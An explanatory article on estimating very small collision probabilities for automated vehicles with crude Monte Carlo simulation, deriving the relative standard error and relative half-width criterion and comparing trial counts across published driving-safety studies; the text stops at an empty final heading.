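# Estimating Very Small Collision Probabilities: Crude Monte Carlo and the Relative Half-Width Criterion

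## What does a crude Monte Carlo test of an automated vehicle estimate?

Crude Monte Carlo estimates the probability of an event by running a random experiment many times and counting how often the event happens. To test an automated vehicle, a car whose software does some or all of the driving, engineers run the software through many short simulated stretches of traffic, called trials or episodes. The fraction of trials that end in a collision is an estimate of the collision probability, p, which is the chance that one trial ends in a collision. The method is called "crude" to distinguish it from refined methods that steer the simulation towards dangerous situations. Collisions are so rare that a tester may need many millions of trials to get a useful estimate. Researchers commonly judge whether an estimate is precise enough by its relative half-width, which compares its uncertainty with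 the size of the probability itself.

Developers use simulation because road testing is slow and expensive. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) calculated from 2013 US figures that an average driver would go 38 years between police-reported crashes. They also cite an estimate that a field trial with instrumented cars on public roads costs at least ten million dollars. A developer who changes the software has to pay to collect the evidence again.

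### Drawing a trial from recorded driving

The tester first needs a model of how other road users behave. To study how an automated car responds when a human driver cuts in ahead of it, Zhao and colleagues used recordings from a programme in Ann Arbor, Michigan, whose vehicles had logged 34.9 million miles of ordinary driving. They found 403,581 lane changes and kept the 173,692 in which the gap between the two cars was closing. They described each one by the speed of the car cutting in, the distance between it and the car behind, and the time to collision, which is that distance divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. They used the recorded frequencies for the speed and fitted standard probability distributions to the distance and the time to collision, so that short gaps are about as rare in the model as in the recordings.

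To draw a trial, the tester picks a speed, a distance and a time to collision at random from those curves, calculates the following car's speed from these three values, and starts the simulation in that state. A probability model like this, fitted to recorded driving, is called a naturalistic driving distribution.

Three numbers are enough for a single lane change, but a stretch of highway with several cars on it takes many more. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, simulated episodes of 400 metres, roughly a quarter of a minute at highway speed. Every tenth of a second their model assigns a probability to each manoeuvre open to each surrounding vehicle: a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right, or one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration. The computer draws one manoeuvre per vehicle, moves everything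 forward, and draws again. If s₀ is the opening arrangement of the vehicles, and sₖ and uₖ are the arrangement and the drawn manoeuvres at step k, the probability of a whole episode x is a long product:

P(x) = P(s₀) × P(u₀ | s₀) × P(u₁ | s₁) × P(u₂ | s₂) × …

Each factor after the first is the probability of the other road users' manoeuvres, given where everyone is at that moment. The vehicle under test chooses its own moves, which are not part of the product, but its position affects what the surrounding drivers are likely to do. Testers can therefore put a new version of the software into the same traffic model and compare the two versions.

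An off-the-shelf traffic simulator is not suitable for this purpose. Feng and colleagues had to replace the standard drivers in SUMO, an open-source simulator, because they behave predictably and by design never crash. The replacements were models fitted to Michigan recordings, but even a well-fitted model may get crashes wrong because the recordings contain so few.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, deal with this by adding human error. At each time step, a simulated driver has some probability of neglecting one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjust the probability of each type of error, by at most a factor of two per round, until the mix of simulated crashes resembles the mix in real crash statistics. In *Part II* (2026), they measured 2.93 crashes per million miles among the simulated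 human drivers, against 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. Since they had tuned the model towards crash statistics, the agreement mostly confirms that the tuning worked. It is weaker evidence that the simulated drivers behave realistically in the seconds before a crash.

Once the traffic is running, the vehicle's software drives through it and the tester scores the trial 1 if a collision occurs and 0 if not. Feng and colleagues count as a crash any contact with a moving or fixed object, at any speed, that causes death, injury or property damage. After n trials with k collisions among them, the estimate is simply the share of ones:

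estimated p = k/n

### How far to trust the count

Suppose the true collision probability is 1 in 100, which is larger than any real test would face but keeps the arithmetic easy. The tester does not know this probability and runs 100 trials.

The trials must be independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the result of another. Drawing a new episode from the naturalistic distribution for each trial achieves this. Cutting one long drive into 400-metre pieces would not give independent trials, because heavy traffic in one piece tends to carry over into the next. Replaying one recorded scene would not either, because a single unlucky scene would count many times.

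On average, the tester will see one collision in the 100 trials. About 37 percent of such experiments produce no collision, another 37 percent produce exactly one, and the remaining 26 percent produce two or more. An estimate of 0 or of 3 in 100 is therefore not unusual. If many testers each ran 100 trials, the average of their estimates would approach the true value of 1 in 100, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased. An unbiased method does not consistently overestimate or underestimate, but the estimate from a single experiment can still be far off in either direction.

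The standard error is the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of the estimates that repeated experiments would give. For crude Monte Carlo it equals the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which follows from the variance of a result that can only be 0 or 1. With a collision probability p of 1 in 100 and n = 10,000 trials, the standard error is about 0.001. Such a test would produce 100 collisions on average, and 90 or 110 would not be surprising.

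The true p is unknown in a real test, so the tester substitutes the estimate for p in the standard error formula and uses the result to build a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value. If the 10,000 trials produced 104 collisions, the estimated p is 0.0104 and its standard error is about 0.00101. For 95 percent confidence, the tester adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives a range from 0.0084 to 0.0124. The multiplier, z, comes from the bell-shaped normal curve, which the scatter of the estimates follows closely when there are plenty of collisions. For 90 percent confidence z is 1.645, and for 80 percent it is 1.28, so accepting less confidence gives a narrower range from the same data.

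The confidence level describes the procedure, not any one result. If many testers repeated the experiment and each computed a 95 percent interval, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. About one experiment in a hundred would by chance produce 125 collisions or more. A tester who counted exactly 125 would compute an interval from 0.0103 to 0.0147, which misses the true value of 0.01, and could not tell from the data that it did.

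The same reasoning applies to crashes on public roads, where miles take the place of trials. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, publishes its crashes per million miles with 95 percent confidence intervals. Simulation lets a developer accumulate crashes faster, but the same number of crashes still gives the same relative precision.

### How small real collision probabilities are

Human driving is the usual benchmark. In its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that police recorded 6,180,241 crashes in 2024, while Americans drove 3.294 trillion miles. That is 1.88 crashes per million miles, or one every 533,000 miles. The rate was similar in 2022 (1.86) and 2023 (1.89), based on the counts in NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*. Fatal crashes are about 170 times rarer, with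 36,297 in 2024, or roughly 1.1 per 100 million miles.

Official statistics more often count deaths than fatal crashes, and the two differ because one crash can kill several people. The rate was 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 and, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, 1.02 in the first half of 2026.

The definition of a crash matters much more than the choice of year. *Human ridehail crash rate benchmark*, from Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, reports 64.9 crashes per million miles for human ride-hail drivers, or one every 15,400 miles. That is about 35 times the police-reported rate. Cruise's figure comes from fleets with their own means of detecting crashes, whereas police files leave out many minor crashes. It also covers only ride-hail driving in the conditions where Cruise planned to operate,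 so the whole gap cannot be attributed to under-reporting.

Simulated vehicles can crash even less often, at least in simple surroundings. Feng and colleagues ran about 234 million episodes of a simulated automated vehicle on a two-lane highway in naturalistic traffic and found a collision probability of 1.58 in 10 million per episode, or about 37 crashes in total. The standard error is about 0.26 in 10 million, so a 90 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 1.2 to 2.0 in 10 million.

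### Per episode, per mile, per hour

A figure such as 1.58 in 10 million has no meaning until someone names the unit. Set beside the human rate of 1.88 in a million it looks about twelve times smaller, but the first is a probability per 400 metres and the second a rate per mile. A mile is 1,609 metres, or 4.02 episodes. As long as the risk is small and spread evenly along the road, the chance of a crash in a mile is 4.02 times the chance in one episode:

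1.58 in 10 million per episode × 4.02 episodes per mile ≈ 6.4 in 10 million per mile

That is 0.64 crashes per million miles, or one every 1.6 million miles. Adding the probabilities slightly overstates the total, because a vehicle that crashes in the first episode does not go on to the second, but at values this small the error is less than one part in a million.

The same experiments can be used to check whether the risk is spread evenly over distance. On a three-lane highway, Feng and colleagues calculated that a given precision would take 100 million episodes of 400 metres or 1.7 million episodes of 25 kilometres. Both come to about 40 million kilometres of driving, as expected if risk grows in proportion to distance. The two-lane road fits less well, since the same precision took 76 million kilometres in 400-metre episodes and 116 million in 4-kilometre ones. Sampling error could explain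 much of that difference, but a conversion from short episodes to long trips is best treated as approximate.

After conversion, the simulated vehicle crashes about a third as often as the national figure for people, but this doesn't show that it drives three times as safely. The simulation had one kind of road and no bad weather, whereas the national figure covers every road in the country. NHTSA also counts a collision between two cars once, although both cars contributed miles, while a simulated test counts every crash that its one vehicle is in. A human driver's chance of being in a crash in a given mile is therefore somewhat higher than 1.88 in a million.

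Converting a crash rate per mile to a rate per hour requires an average speed. The human rate becomes about 56 crashes per million hours at 30 miles an hour, and twice that at 60. Some tests use units that outsiders can't convert without more information. In the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, a trial was one lap of a route through the Mcity test facility in Michigan, but the researchers reported their result per mile, as 3.01 crashes per thousand miles for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They made dangerous encounters more frequent and corrected for this afterwards, but they estimated the same quantity that crude Monte Carlo would.

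| Driving | Source | Crashes per million miles | Miles per crash | 400-metre stretches per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US traffic in 2024, fatal crashes | NHTSA | 0.011 | 91 million | 365 million |
| Simulated vehicle, two-lane highway | Feng and colleagues | 0.64 | 1.6 million | 6.3 million |
| All US traffic in 2024, police-reported crashes | NHTSA | 1.88 | 533,000 | 2.1 million |
| Human ride-hail drivers | Cruise | 64.9 | 15,400 | 62,000 |
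| Autoware.Universe, simulated urban route | Liu and colleagues | 3,010 | 332 | 1,340 |

The last column shows how much harder the problem is in practice than in the easy example. Ten thousand trials were enough to estimate a probability of 1 in 100 fairly well. A tester who ran that many episodes with the highway vehicle of Feng and colleagues would see no collision in about 998 out of 1,000 such experiments.

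## Why does the same number of trials give a worse answer when collisions are rarer?

Feng and colleagues simulated 234 million highway episodes in 2023 and recorded about 37 crashes, which gives a standard error of about 16 percent of their estimate. A tester who runs only 10,000 trials of a vehicle that crashes once in 100 trials gets a standard error of 10 percent of the estimate, even though the first test has over 20,000 times as many trials. The reason is the variance of a score that can only be 0 or 1.

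### From one trial to many

The variance of a random result is the average squared distance between the result and its mean. One trial scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its mean is p. A collision lies 1 − p away from that mean, and a trial without one lies p away. Weighting each squared distance by its probability gives

variance of one trial = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

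The number of collisions, k, is the sum of n such scores. Because the trials are independent, the variances of the scores add up, so the variance of k is np(1 − p). If a collision in one trial made a collision in the next more likely, the true variance would be larger.

The estimate is k/n, and dividing a random quantity by n divides its variance by n²:

variance of estimated p = np(1 − p)/n² = p(1 − p)/n

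The square root of this is the standard error. Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative standard error, which expresses the typical error as a share of the probability itself:

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, so the relative standard error is approximately 1/√(np). Here np is the expected number of collisions, so 25 expected collisions give a relative standard error of about 20 percent and 100 give about 10 percent, whatever the individual values of n and p.

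The literature uses "relative error" for several versions of this quantity. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026), a paper on decisions under rare catastrophic risks, divides the standard deviation of a single trial by p to get √((1 − p)/p). *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the square of that, (1 − p)/p. *Minimum-Variance Importance-Sampling Bernoulli Estimator for Fast Simulation of Linear Block Codes* (2013), a paper on rare decoding errors in digital communication, uses the version for n trials derived above. All of them grow without limit as p approaches zero.

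### Smaller errors that matter more

The formulas seem to contradict each other. The variance p(1 − p)/n shrinks as p falls, so a test of a safer vehicle has a smaller error, yet the relative standard error grows. Both are true, as a test of 10,000 trials shows for three different vehicles:

| Collision probability, p | Expected collisions | Standard error | Relative standard error | Chance of seeing no collision |
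|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.001 | 10 percent | practically zero |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 100 percent | 37 percent |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1,000 percent | 99 percent |

From the first row to the last, p falls by a factor of 10,000, but the standard error falls by a factor of only 100 because it is roughly proportional to the square root of p. Relative to p, the standard error is therefore 100 times larger in the last row. Its absolute value is small there because almost every experiment gives the same wrong estimate, exactly zero.

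*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) shows the same pattern in driving simulations. It reports 100,000 ordinary trials of an automated car among five others on a two-kilometre stretch of highway. The paper counts trials in which the time to collision dropped below a threshold, rather than collisions themselves, so lowering the threshold makes the event rarer. At 0.20 seconds, the estimated probability was 0.00185 with a standard error of 0.000136, or 7 percent of the estimate. At 0.14 seconds, the estimate was 0.00002 with a standard error of 0.0000141. The second standard error is almost ten times smaller, but it is 71 percent of its estimate.

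Those two estimates correspond to 185 events and 2 events, and 1/√185 and 1/√2 are indeed 7 and 71 percent. A longer run of 1.3 million trials estimated the smaller probability at 0.0000124, so the shorter run's estimate was about 60 percent too high.

Absolute error is of little use for a tiny probability because decisions based on the estimate concern ratios. Suppose one vehicle crashes once in a million episodes and another once in 100 million. The probabilities differ by less than 0.000001, but over a billion episodes of 400 metres, about 250 million miles, the first vehicle would have 1,000 crashes and the second 10. A test with a standard error of 0.00001 is too imprecise to distinguish the two vehicles.

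*Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) notes that an estimate of a small mean that is accurate in absolute terms is typically inaccurate in relative terms. For example, if a vehicle crashes once in a million trials, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.000001 but has a relative error of 100 percent. According to *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022), precision matters in practice because developers want to compare prototypes whose safety is often very similar, which requires errors smaller than the difference between them.

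Estimating p itself requires a small relative error. A regulator who only needs to know that p lies below some limit can tolerate a large one, and checking the limit often takes fewer trials.

### When the test finds nothing

In the last row of the table, each trial has no collision with probability 0.999999, so the chance that all 10,000 trials have none is 0.999999 to the power of 10,000, or about 99 percent. In nearly all the remaining experiments, the tester sees exactly one collision and estimates the probability as 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times too high.

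With 10,000 trials, the only possible estimates are 0, 0.0001, 0.0002 and so on. The true value is 0.000001, so every tester's estimate is either zero or at least 100 times too high. If 99 testers get zero and one gets 0.0001, their estimates still average out to the true value.

A tester who sees no collisions can't fix this by computing a confidence interval in the usual way, because using the estimate of zero in place of p makes the standard error zero too. Tuffin's lecture slides, *Rare event simulation*, note that in most such experiments the interval runs from 0 to 0. The interval has no width even though the tester knows very little about the size of p. In this example, a nominal 95 percent interval misses the true value 99 times in 100.

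*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an automated truck's planning software in simulated cut-ins, with random errors added to the truck's perception of where the other vehicle was. In 2,000 ordinary trials, which took more than 26 hours, the truck had no collisions. By contrast, the Intelligent Driver Model, a textbook formula for following the car ahead, crashed in 40.1 percent of its trials. At that rate, 2,000 trials give a relative standard error of under 3 percent.

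Two search methods that steered the perception errors towards dangerous values each found collisions within 300 episodes, so the commercial planner's collision probability was not zero. However, the share of steered episodes that ended in a collision is not an estimate of p.

Observing no collisions also gives little information about how rare they are. A planner that crashes on average once in 2,000 trials would still have no collisions in 37 percent of 2,000-trial tests. At this simulation's speed of about 47 seconds per trial, a planner that crashes on average once in a million trials would take an average of 18 months to produce its first collision.

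### Why the number of trials must grow as 1/p

A tester might hope that a sharper analysis would reduce the number of trials. Let ε be the largest relative error that the tester will accept, for example 0.2. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can stray far from its mean, gives a first answer. Lam and Meesena and both papers by Arief's group use this inequality or a close relative of it:

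chance that the estimate misses p by more than εp ≤ (1 − p)/(npε²)

If p falls to a tenth of its value, a tester can keep the right-hand side the same by running ten times as many trials, so a number of trials proportional to 1/p is enough. The inequality does not show that the number must grow this fast, because it holds for every distribution and is often loose. With 100 expected collisions and ε = 0.2, the right-hand side is about 25 percent, while the true chance that the estimate is off by more than 20 percent is about 4 percent.

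In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Arief and colleagues rule this out by considering the number of collisions, k. The estimate k/n lies within εp of the true value only if k lies within εnp of np. In the example with 10,000 trials and p = 0.000001, np is 0.01, so an accuracy of 20 percent requires between 0.008 and 0.012 collisions. No experiment can produce that, because k must be a whole number, and zero is too few while one is far too many. For any ε below 1, the chance of missing the required accuracy tends to one as np tends to zero.

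The same reasoning gives a minimum number of trials. The acceptable range for the number of collisions runs from np(1 − ε) to np(1 + ε). When ε is below 1, this range excludes zero, and it includes 1 only if np(1 + ε) is at least 1. With fewer than 1/((1 + ε)p) trials, the test is therefore certain to fail. For ε = 0.2 and p = 0.000001, that minimum is about 830,000 trials.

Running the minimum number of trials does not make an accurate estimate likely. If a tester runs exactly 1/p trials, the estimate is accurate enough only when exactly one collision occurs, and 63 percent of experiments give some other count. With ten expected collisions, any count from 8 to 12 is accurate enough, but 43 percent of experiments fall outside that range. With 100 expected collisions, the acceptable range is 80 to 120, and about 4 percent of experiments miss it. When p is small, these percentages depend almost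 entirely on np, the expected number of collisions. To keep the failure rate near 4 percent, a tester must therefore run about 100/p trials, however small p is.

The same scaling appears in other fields. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) gives a sample size of order 1/p for crude Monte Carlo, and the 2013 paper on communication codes gives about 100/p for a relative error of 10 percent. For near mid-air collisions with a probability of one in a billion, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) puts the requirement at billions of simulated encounters. Even five billion encounters would produce only about five events, with a relative standard error of 45 percent.

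A better formula applied to the same zeros and ones would not help much either. *An unbiased estimate for the mean of a {0,1} random variable* (2013) refers to a lower bound on the number of samples that any method needs, and the estimator it proposes needs close to the number a tester would need if p were known in advance. Methods that avoid the 1/p growth change which trials the computer draws.

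A small change in the definition of an event can greatly increase the number of trials needed. When O'Kelly and colleagues lowered their threshold from 0.20 to 0.14 seconds, the probability in their longer run fell by a factor of 150, so the same relative precision would take 150 times as many trials. Arief and colleagues prove more generally, in their 2021 appendix, that if p falls exponentially as a rarity parameter rises and n grows only as a power of that parameter, the chance of missing any given relative accuracy tends to one.

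The tester also cannot choose a safe number of trials in advance without knowing something about p. For any n, the test cannot estimate p to within a relative error of ε if p is below 1/((1 + ε)n). The 2007 paper on inverse sampling states that without a positive lower bound on the mean, no fixed sample size guarantees a given relative precision and confidence level. In practice, a tester has to guess p from earlier versions of the software or use the results to decide when to stop.

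### What each collision adds

A test with 100 collisions in 10,000 trials and one with 100 collisions in 100 million trials both have a relative standard error of about 10 percent. In the larger test, one more trial without a collision lowers the estimate by one part in 100 million, while one more collision raises it by 1 percent. Trials without collisions are still needed for the denominator of k/n, but extra trials improve the relative precision only to the extent that they produce more collisions.

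*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) compares two automated vehicles on a simulated highway, in episodes of 400 metres. The first had one accident per 513,000 miles and the second had one per 1.54 million miles, a third of the rate. Neither had an accident in 2,000 kilometres of ordinary simulation, or 5,000 episodes. At those rates, a test of that length would include an accident about once in 400 attempts for the first vehicle and once in 1,200 for the second.

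The researchers then ran both vehicles until the estimates reached the same relative precision. The first needed 43.9 million episodes and the second 141 million, 3.2 times as many. Given their accident rates, the two vehicles would be expected to have nearly the same number of accidents in these runs, about 21 for the first and 23 for the second. On 500 processor cores, the tests took about 19 hours and 65 hours.

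A safer vehicle therefore needs more trials to estimate its collision probability with the same relative precision. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the wider problem that most data contain very little information about the rare events of interest, and that the informative share shrinks further as safety improves. The paper mainly concerns training neural networks, where the lack of useful examples makes learning difficult, but it also applies the idea to safety testing.

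Leaving out the trials that look harmless can make the estimate too low. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that pattern holds for the vehicle under test, a tester who discards ordinary-looking situations will also discard many of the crashes.

The square root in the formula also means that halving the relative standard error takes four times as many expected collisions, and so four times as many trials. *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry*, a review of methods for computational chemistry, calls this rate of improvement "painstakingly slow". For a vehicle with p = 0.000001, a relative standard error of 20 percent takes 25 million trials, 10 percent takes 100 million, 5 percent takes 400 million and 1 percent takes 10 billion.

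These numbers matter most when a developer is comparing a new version of the software with the old one. Suppose the old version crashes once in a million episodes and the new one 20 percent less often. In 100 million episodes of each, the old version should crash about 100 times and the new one about 80. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 180, or about 13 crashes, so the expected gap of 20 is only 1.5 standard errors. Two identical versions would differ by at least that much in roughly one comparison out of seven. With 400 million episodes of each version, about 100 million miles apiece, the expected gap rises to about three standard errors.

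## What is the relative half-width, and how many trials does it demand?

Whether 100 million episodes are enough depends on how precise the estimate needs to be. Zhao and colleagues expressed that precision as a relative half-width in their 2016 study of lane changes, which Feng and colleagues cite for the measure in their 2023 paper.

A confidence interval extends equally far above and below the estimate, and that distance is its half-width. It equals z times the standard error. Zhao and colleagues divide it by the probability they want to estimate:

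relative half-width = (z × standard error) / p

It is therefore z times the relative standard error of the previous section.

In the earlier example with 104 collisions in 10,000 trials, the half-width at 95 percent confidence was about 0.002. Dividing by the estimate of 0.0104 gives a relative half-width of 0.19, so the interval reaches 19 percent above and below the estimate. The same data give 0.16 at 90 percent confidence and 0.12 at 80 percent, so a relative half-width means little without its confidence level.

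### From the definition to a number of trials

To turn the measure into a number of trials, Zhao and colleagues choose a threshold, β, and require the relative half-width to be no larger. The standard error of crude Monte Carlo is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the condition is

z × √(p(1 − p)/n) / p ≤ β

Moving the lower p under the square root cancels one factor of p:

z × √((1 − p)/(np)) ≤ β

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the required number of trials:

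n ≥ (z/β)² × (1 − p)/p

The first factor depends only on the precision the tester wants, and the second only on how rare collisions are. When p is tiny, (1 − p)/p is approximately 1/p, the growth derived in the previous section.

The formula assumes that the estimates are approximately normally distributed. With a threshold of 0.3 at 95 percent confidence, it requires 43 expected collisions, compared with about 222 under Chebyshev's inequality. This calculation does not show how accurate the normal approximation is with only a few dozen collisions.

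Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, write the requirement in a more general form:

n ≥ z²σ² / (β²μ²)

Here μ is the mean and σ² the variance of a single trial's result, and the tester estimates both from the test results. If every trial scores 0 or 1, then μ is p and σ² is p(1 − p), which gives the formula above. The general formula also works for other scores, including the weighted results of importance sampling.

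To estimate injury rates, Zhao and colleagues scored each simulated crash by its probability of moderate to fatal injury, calculated from the speed difference at impact, and scored every other trial as zero. The precision then depends on how much the injury risk varies between crashes as well as on the number of crashes. If c is the standard deviation of that risk divided by its mean, the general formula gives about (1 + c²) times as many trials as a simple count of crashes. Zhao and colleagues calculated that ordinary driving would require 47.0 million miles for injuries and 47.1 million for crashes, which suggests that the injury risk varied little between their simulated crashes.

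### Counting collisions

The tester does not know p, so k/n has to take its place. Substituting k/n for p turns (1 − p)/(np) into exactly 1/k − 1/n, and the measure becomes

relative half-width = z × √(1/k − 1/n)

In a test with millions of trials, 1/n is negligible and the relative half-width is z/√k. The tester meets the threshold once the number of collisions reaches about (z/β)². The table lists some common combinations, and its third column converts each one to 95 percent confidence so the thresholds are comparable.

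| Threshold, β | Confidence level | Equivalent threshold at 95 percent | Collisions needed | Trials needed if p is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 percent | 0.36 | 30 | 30 million |
| 0.2 | 80 percent | 0.31 | 41 | 41 million |
| 0.3 | 95 percent | 0.30 | 43 | 43 million |
| 0.2 | 95 percent | 0.20 | 96 | 96 million |
| 0.1 | 95 percent | 0.10 | 384 | 384 million |

A threshold of 0.2 at 80 percent confidence needs almost the same number of collisions as a threshold of 0.3 at 95 percent. Raising the confidence level from 80 to 95 percent at a fixed threshold multiplies the number of trials needed by about 2.3.

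The relative half-width shrinks as a simulation records more collisions. It is undefined before the first one, because the estimated collision probability is zero and the formula divides by that estimate. At 95 percent confidence, it is about 1.96 after one collision, 0.62 after ten, 0.44 after twenty and 0.30 after 43.

Between collisions, n grows while k stays the same, so the relative half-width rises very slightly. Trials without a collision therefore bring the simulation no closer to the threshold.

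With a threshold of 0.3 at 95 percent confidence, the tester keeps going until the 43rd collision. An interval computed at that point may not have 95 percent coverage.

### How the number grows

At 95 percent confidence and a relative half-width threshold of 0.3, the tester needs about 42.7/p trials. The last column of the next table gives the computing time at 600 trials a second, a rate slightly below what Feng and colleagues reached on 500 processor cores in 2021.

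| Collision probability, p | Trials needed | Time at 600 trials a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,230 | 7 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 42,600 | 71 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 427,000 | 12 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.27 million | 2 hours |
| 1 in a million | 42.7 million | 20 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 427 million | 8 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 4.27 billion | 82 days |

These times apply to simple simulated vehicles in simple traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) describes tests of the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in a more elaborate simulator. About 6,000 episodes took 936 hours on several rented servers with 36 cores each, or more than nine minutes per episode. That was enough for this system because it crashed about four times per thousand miles. At the same pace, testing a vehicle with a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 per episode would take more than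 seven years, and testing one with a probability of 1 in a million would take about 760 years.

A tester who uses the table to choose the number of trials must first guess p. Suppose the guess is 1 in a million and the true value is half that. A run of 42.7 million trials then produces about 21 collisions instead of 43, and the relative half-width is 0.42. If the true value is twice the guess, the same run produces about 85 collisions, and the tester could have stopped halfway. An error in the guess therefore does the most harm when the vehicle is safer than expected.

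### Thresholds in published studies

Published studies use different thresholds, confidence levels and definitions of a trial, so readers cannot compare their trial counts directly. Zhao and colleagues treat a simulation as converged when the relative half-width falls below 0.2 at 80 percent confidence. They apply this rule to conflicts as well as crashes. A conflict occurs when the automated vehicle enters a zone around the car cutting in, from 4 feet ahead of that car to 30 feet behind it.

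They needed 5,900 ordinary lane changes to estimate the conflict probability, which implies that about 0.7 percent of lane changes led to a conflict. For crashes, they report needing 47.1 million miles. They calculated such distances by multiplying the number of lane changes by 7.64 miles, the average distance between relevant lane changes in the recordings, so the crash figure corresponds to about 6.2 million simulated lane changes. Both estimates need about 41 events, but crashes are so much rarer that estimating their probability takes about a thousand times as many trials.

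Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, kept the threshold of 0.2 and the 80 percent confidence level but fitted more flexible curves to the same lane-change recordings. They calculated how many crude Monte Carlo trials would be needed, without running them. An accelerated simulation had given them a collision probability of 7.4 in 10 million per lane change, for which the formula gives 55 million trials. Their 80 percent interval for the probability was 7.0 to 7.8 in 10 million, so the number of trials needed could be anywhere from about 53 to 59 million.

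That is nine times the number of lane changes in the 2016 study, at the same threshold and confidence level. The collision probability in the 2017 simulation must therefore be about one-ninth of that in the 2016 study. The number of trials required depends on the traffic model as well as the vehicle, because changing the traffic model changes p.

In their 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues use a relative half-width threshold of 0.3 and plot 90 percent confidence bands. For the two-lane highway with 400-metre episodes, they report that ordinary simulation needs 190 million trials. The formula gives the same number at 90 percent confidence, which requires 30 collisions at a probability of 1.58 in 10 million per trial. At 95 percent confidence, it gives 270 million.

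The full run of 234 million ordinary episodes, with about 37 crashes, has a relative half-width of 0.27 at 90 percent confidence and 0.32 at 95 percent. It therefore meets a threshold of 0.3 only at 90 percent confidence.

The 2021 trial counts are harder to match with the formula. That paper also uses a threshold of 0.3 and 90 percent confidence bands, but its runs for the two vehicles would contain only about 21 and 23 accidents on average, while the formula requires 30. At 90 percent confidence, 21 and 23 accidents give relative half-widths of about 0.36 and 0.34. The half-widths fall to 0.3 only if the confidence level is lowered to about 84 percent.

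One possible reason is luck. The number of trials needed to reach the 30th collision varies between experiments, with a standard deviation of about 18 percent of its average. If collisions happen to come unusually early, the experiment meets the threshold in fewer trials. This could easily explain one of the two shortfalls, but it is a less convincing explanation for both.

*Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) addresses this kind of luck. It reports needing 121 million ordinary tests to reach its threshold, with 90 percent intervals. The researchers then shuffled the test results into a new random order 200 times and recorded how many tests each order needed. The resulting range is more informative than the count from a single order.

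Other studies use different thresholds. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) uses 0.2 for cut-ins, and the slowest of the three methods it compares needed 190,000 tests. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) uses 0.1 for overtaking. Ordinary simulation needed only 55,000 tests to meet that threshold because simulated accidents were common. The formula implies an accident in 0.3 to 0.7 percent of tests, depending on the confidence level. At a collision probability of 1 in 10 million, a threshold of 0.1 at 95 percent confidence would take 3.8 billion trials.

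### Longer episodes cover the same distance

On the three-lane highway that Feng and colleagues simulated in 2023, all four episode lengths need about the same total distance. The longest episode, 25 kilometres, is roughly an average American commute.

| Episode length | Trials needed | Implied collision probability per episode | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 metres | 100 million | 0.3 in a million | 40 million km |
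| 2 kilometres | 25 million | 1.2 in a million | 50 million km |
| 4 kilometres | 9.4 million | 3.2 in a million | 38 million km |
| 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 18 in a million | 43 million km |

The third column reverses the formula by dividing 30 collisions by the number of trials. The result rises roughly in proportion to the episode length, so the total distance stays between 38 and 50 million kilometres.

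Computing time also depends mostly on distance, because the simulator moves every vehicle forward ten times for each simulated second. A tester therefore saves little by using longer episodes.

Some of the published test counts are too large to carry out in practice. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car running Autoware software around a four-kilometre highway track in Michigan while a computer supplied virtual traffic. They report that testing in ordinary traffic would require 25 million tests. If one test is one lap, that is 100 million kilometres, or more than a century of non-stop driving at 100 kilometres an hour. They give 21 million tests for the urban track at Mcity and 8.9 million for a simulated German roundabout. All three counts use a relative half-width threshold of 0.3.

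These numbers are a useful yardstick for faster methods. They also depend on the traffic model, and the researchers used a simplified one for the two tracks to make the experiment more manageable.

### A brute-force run

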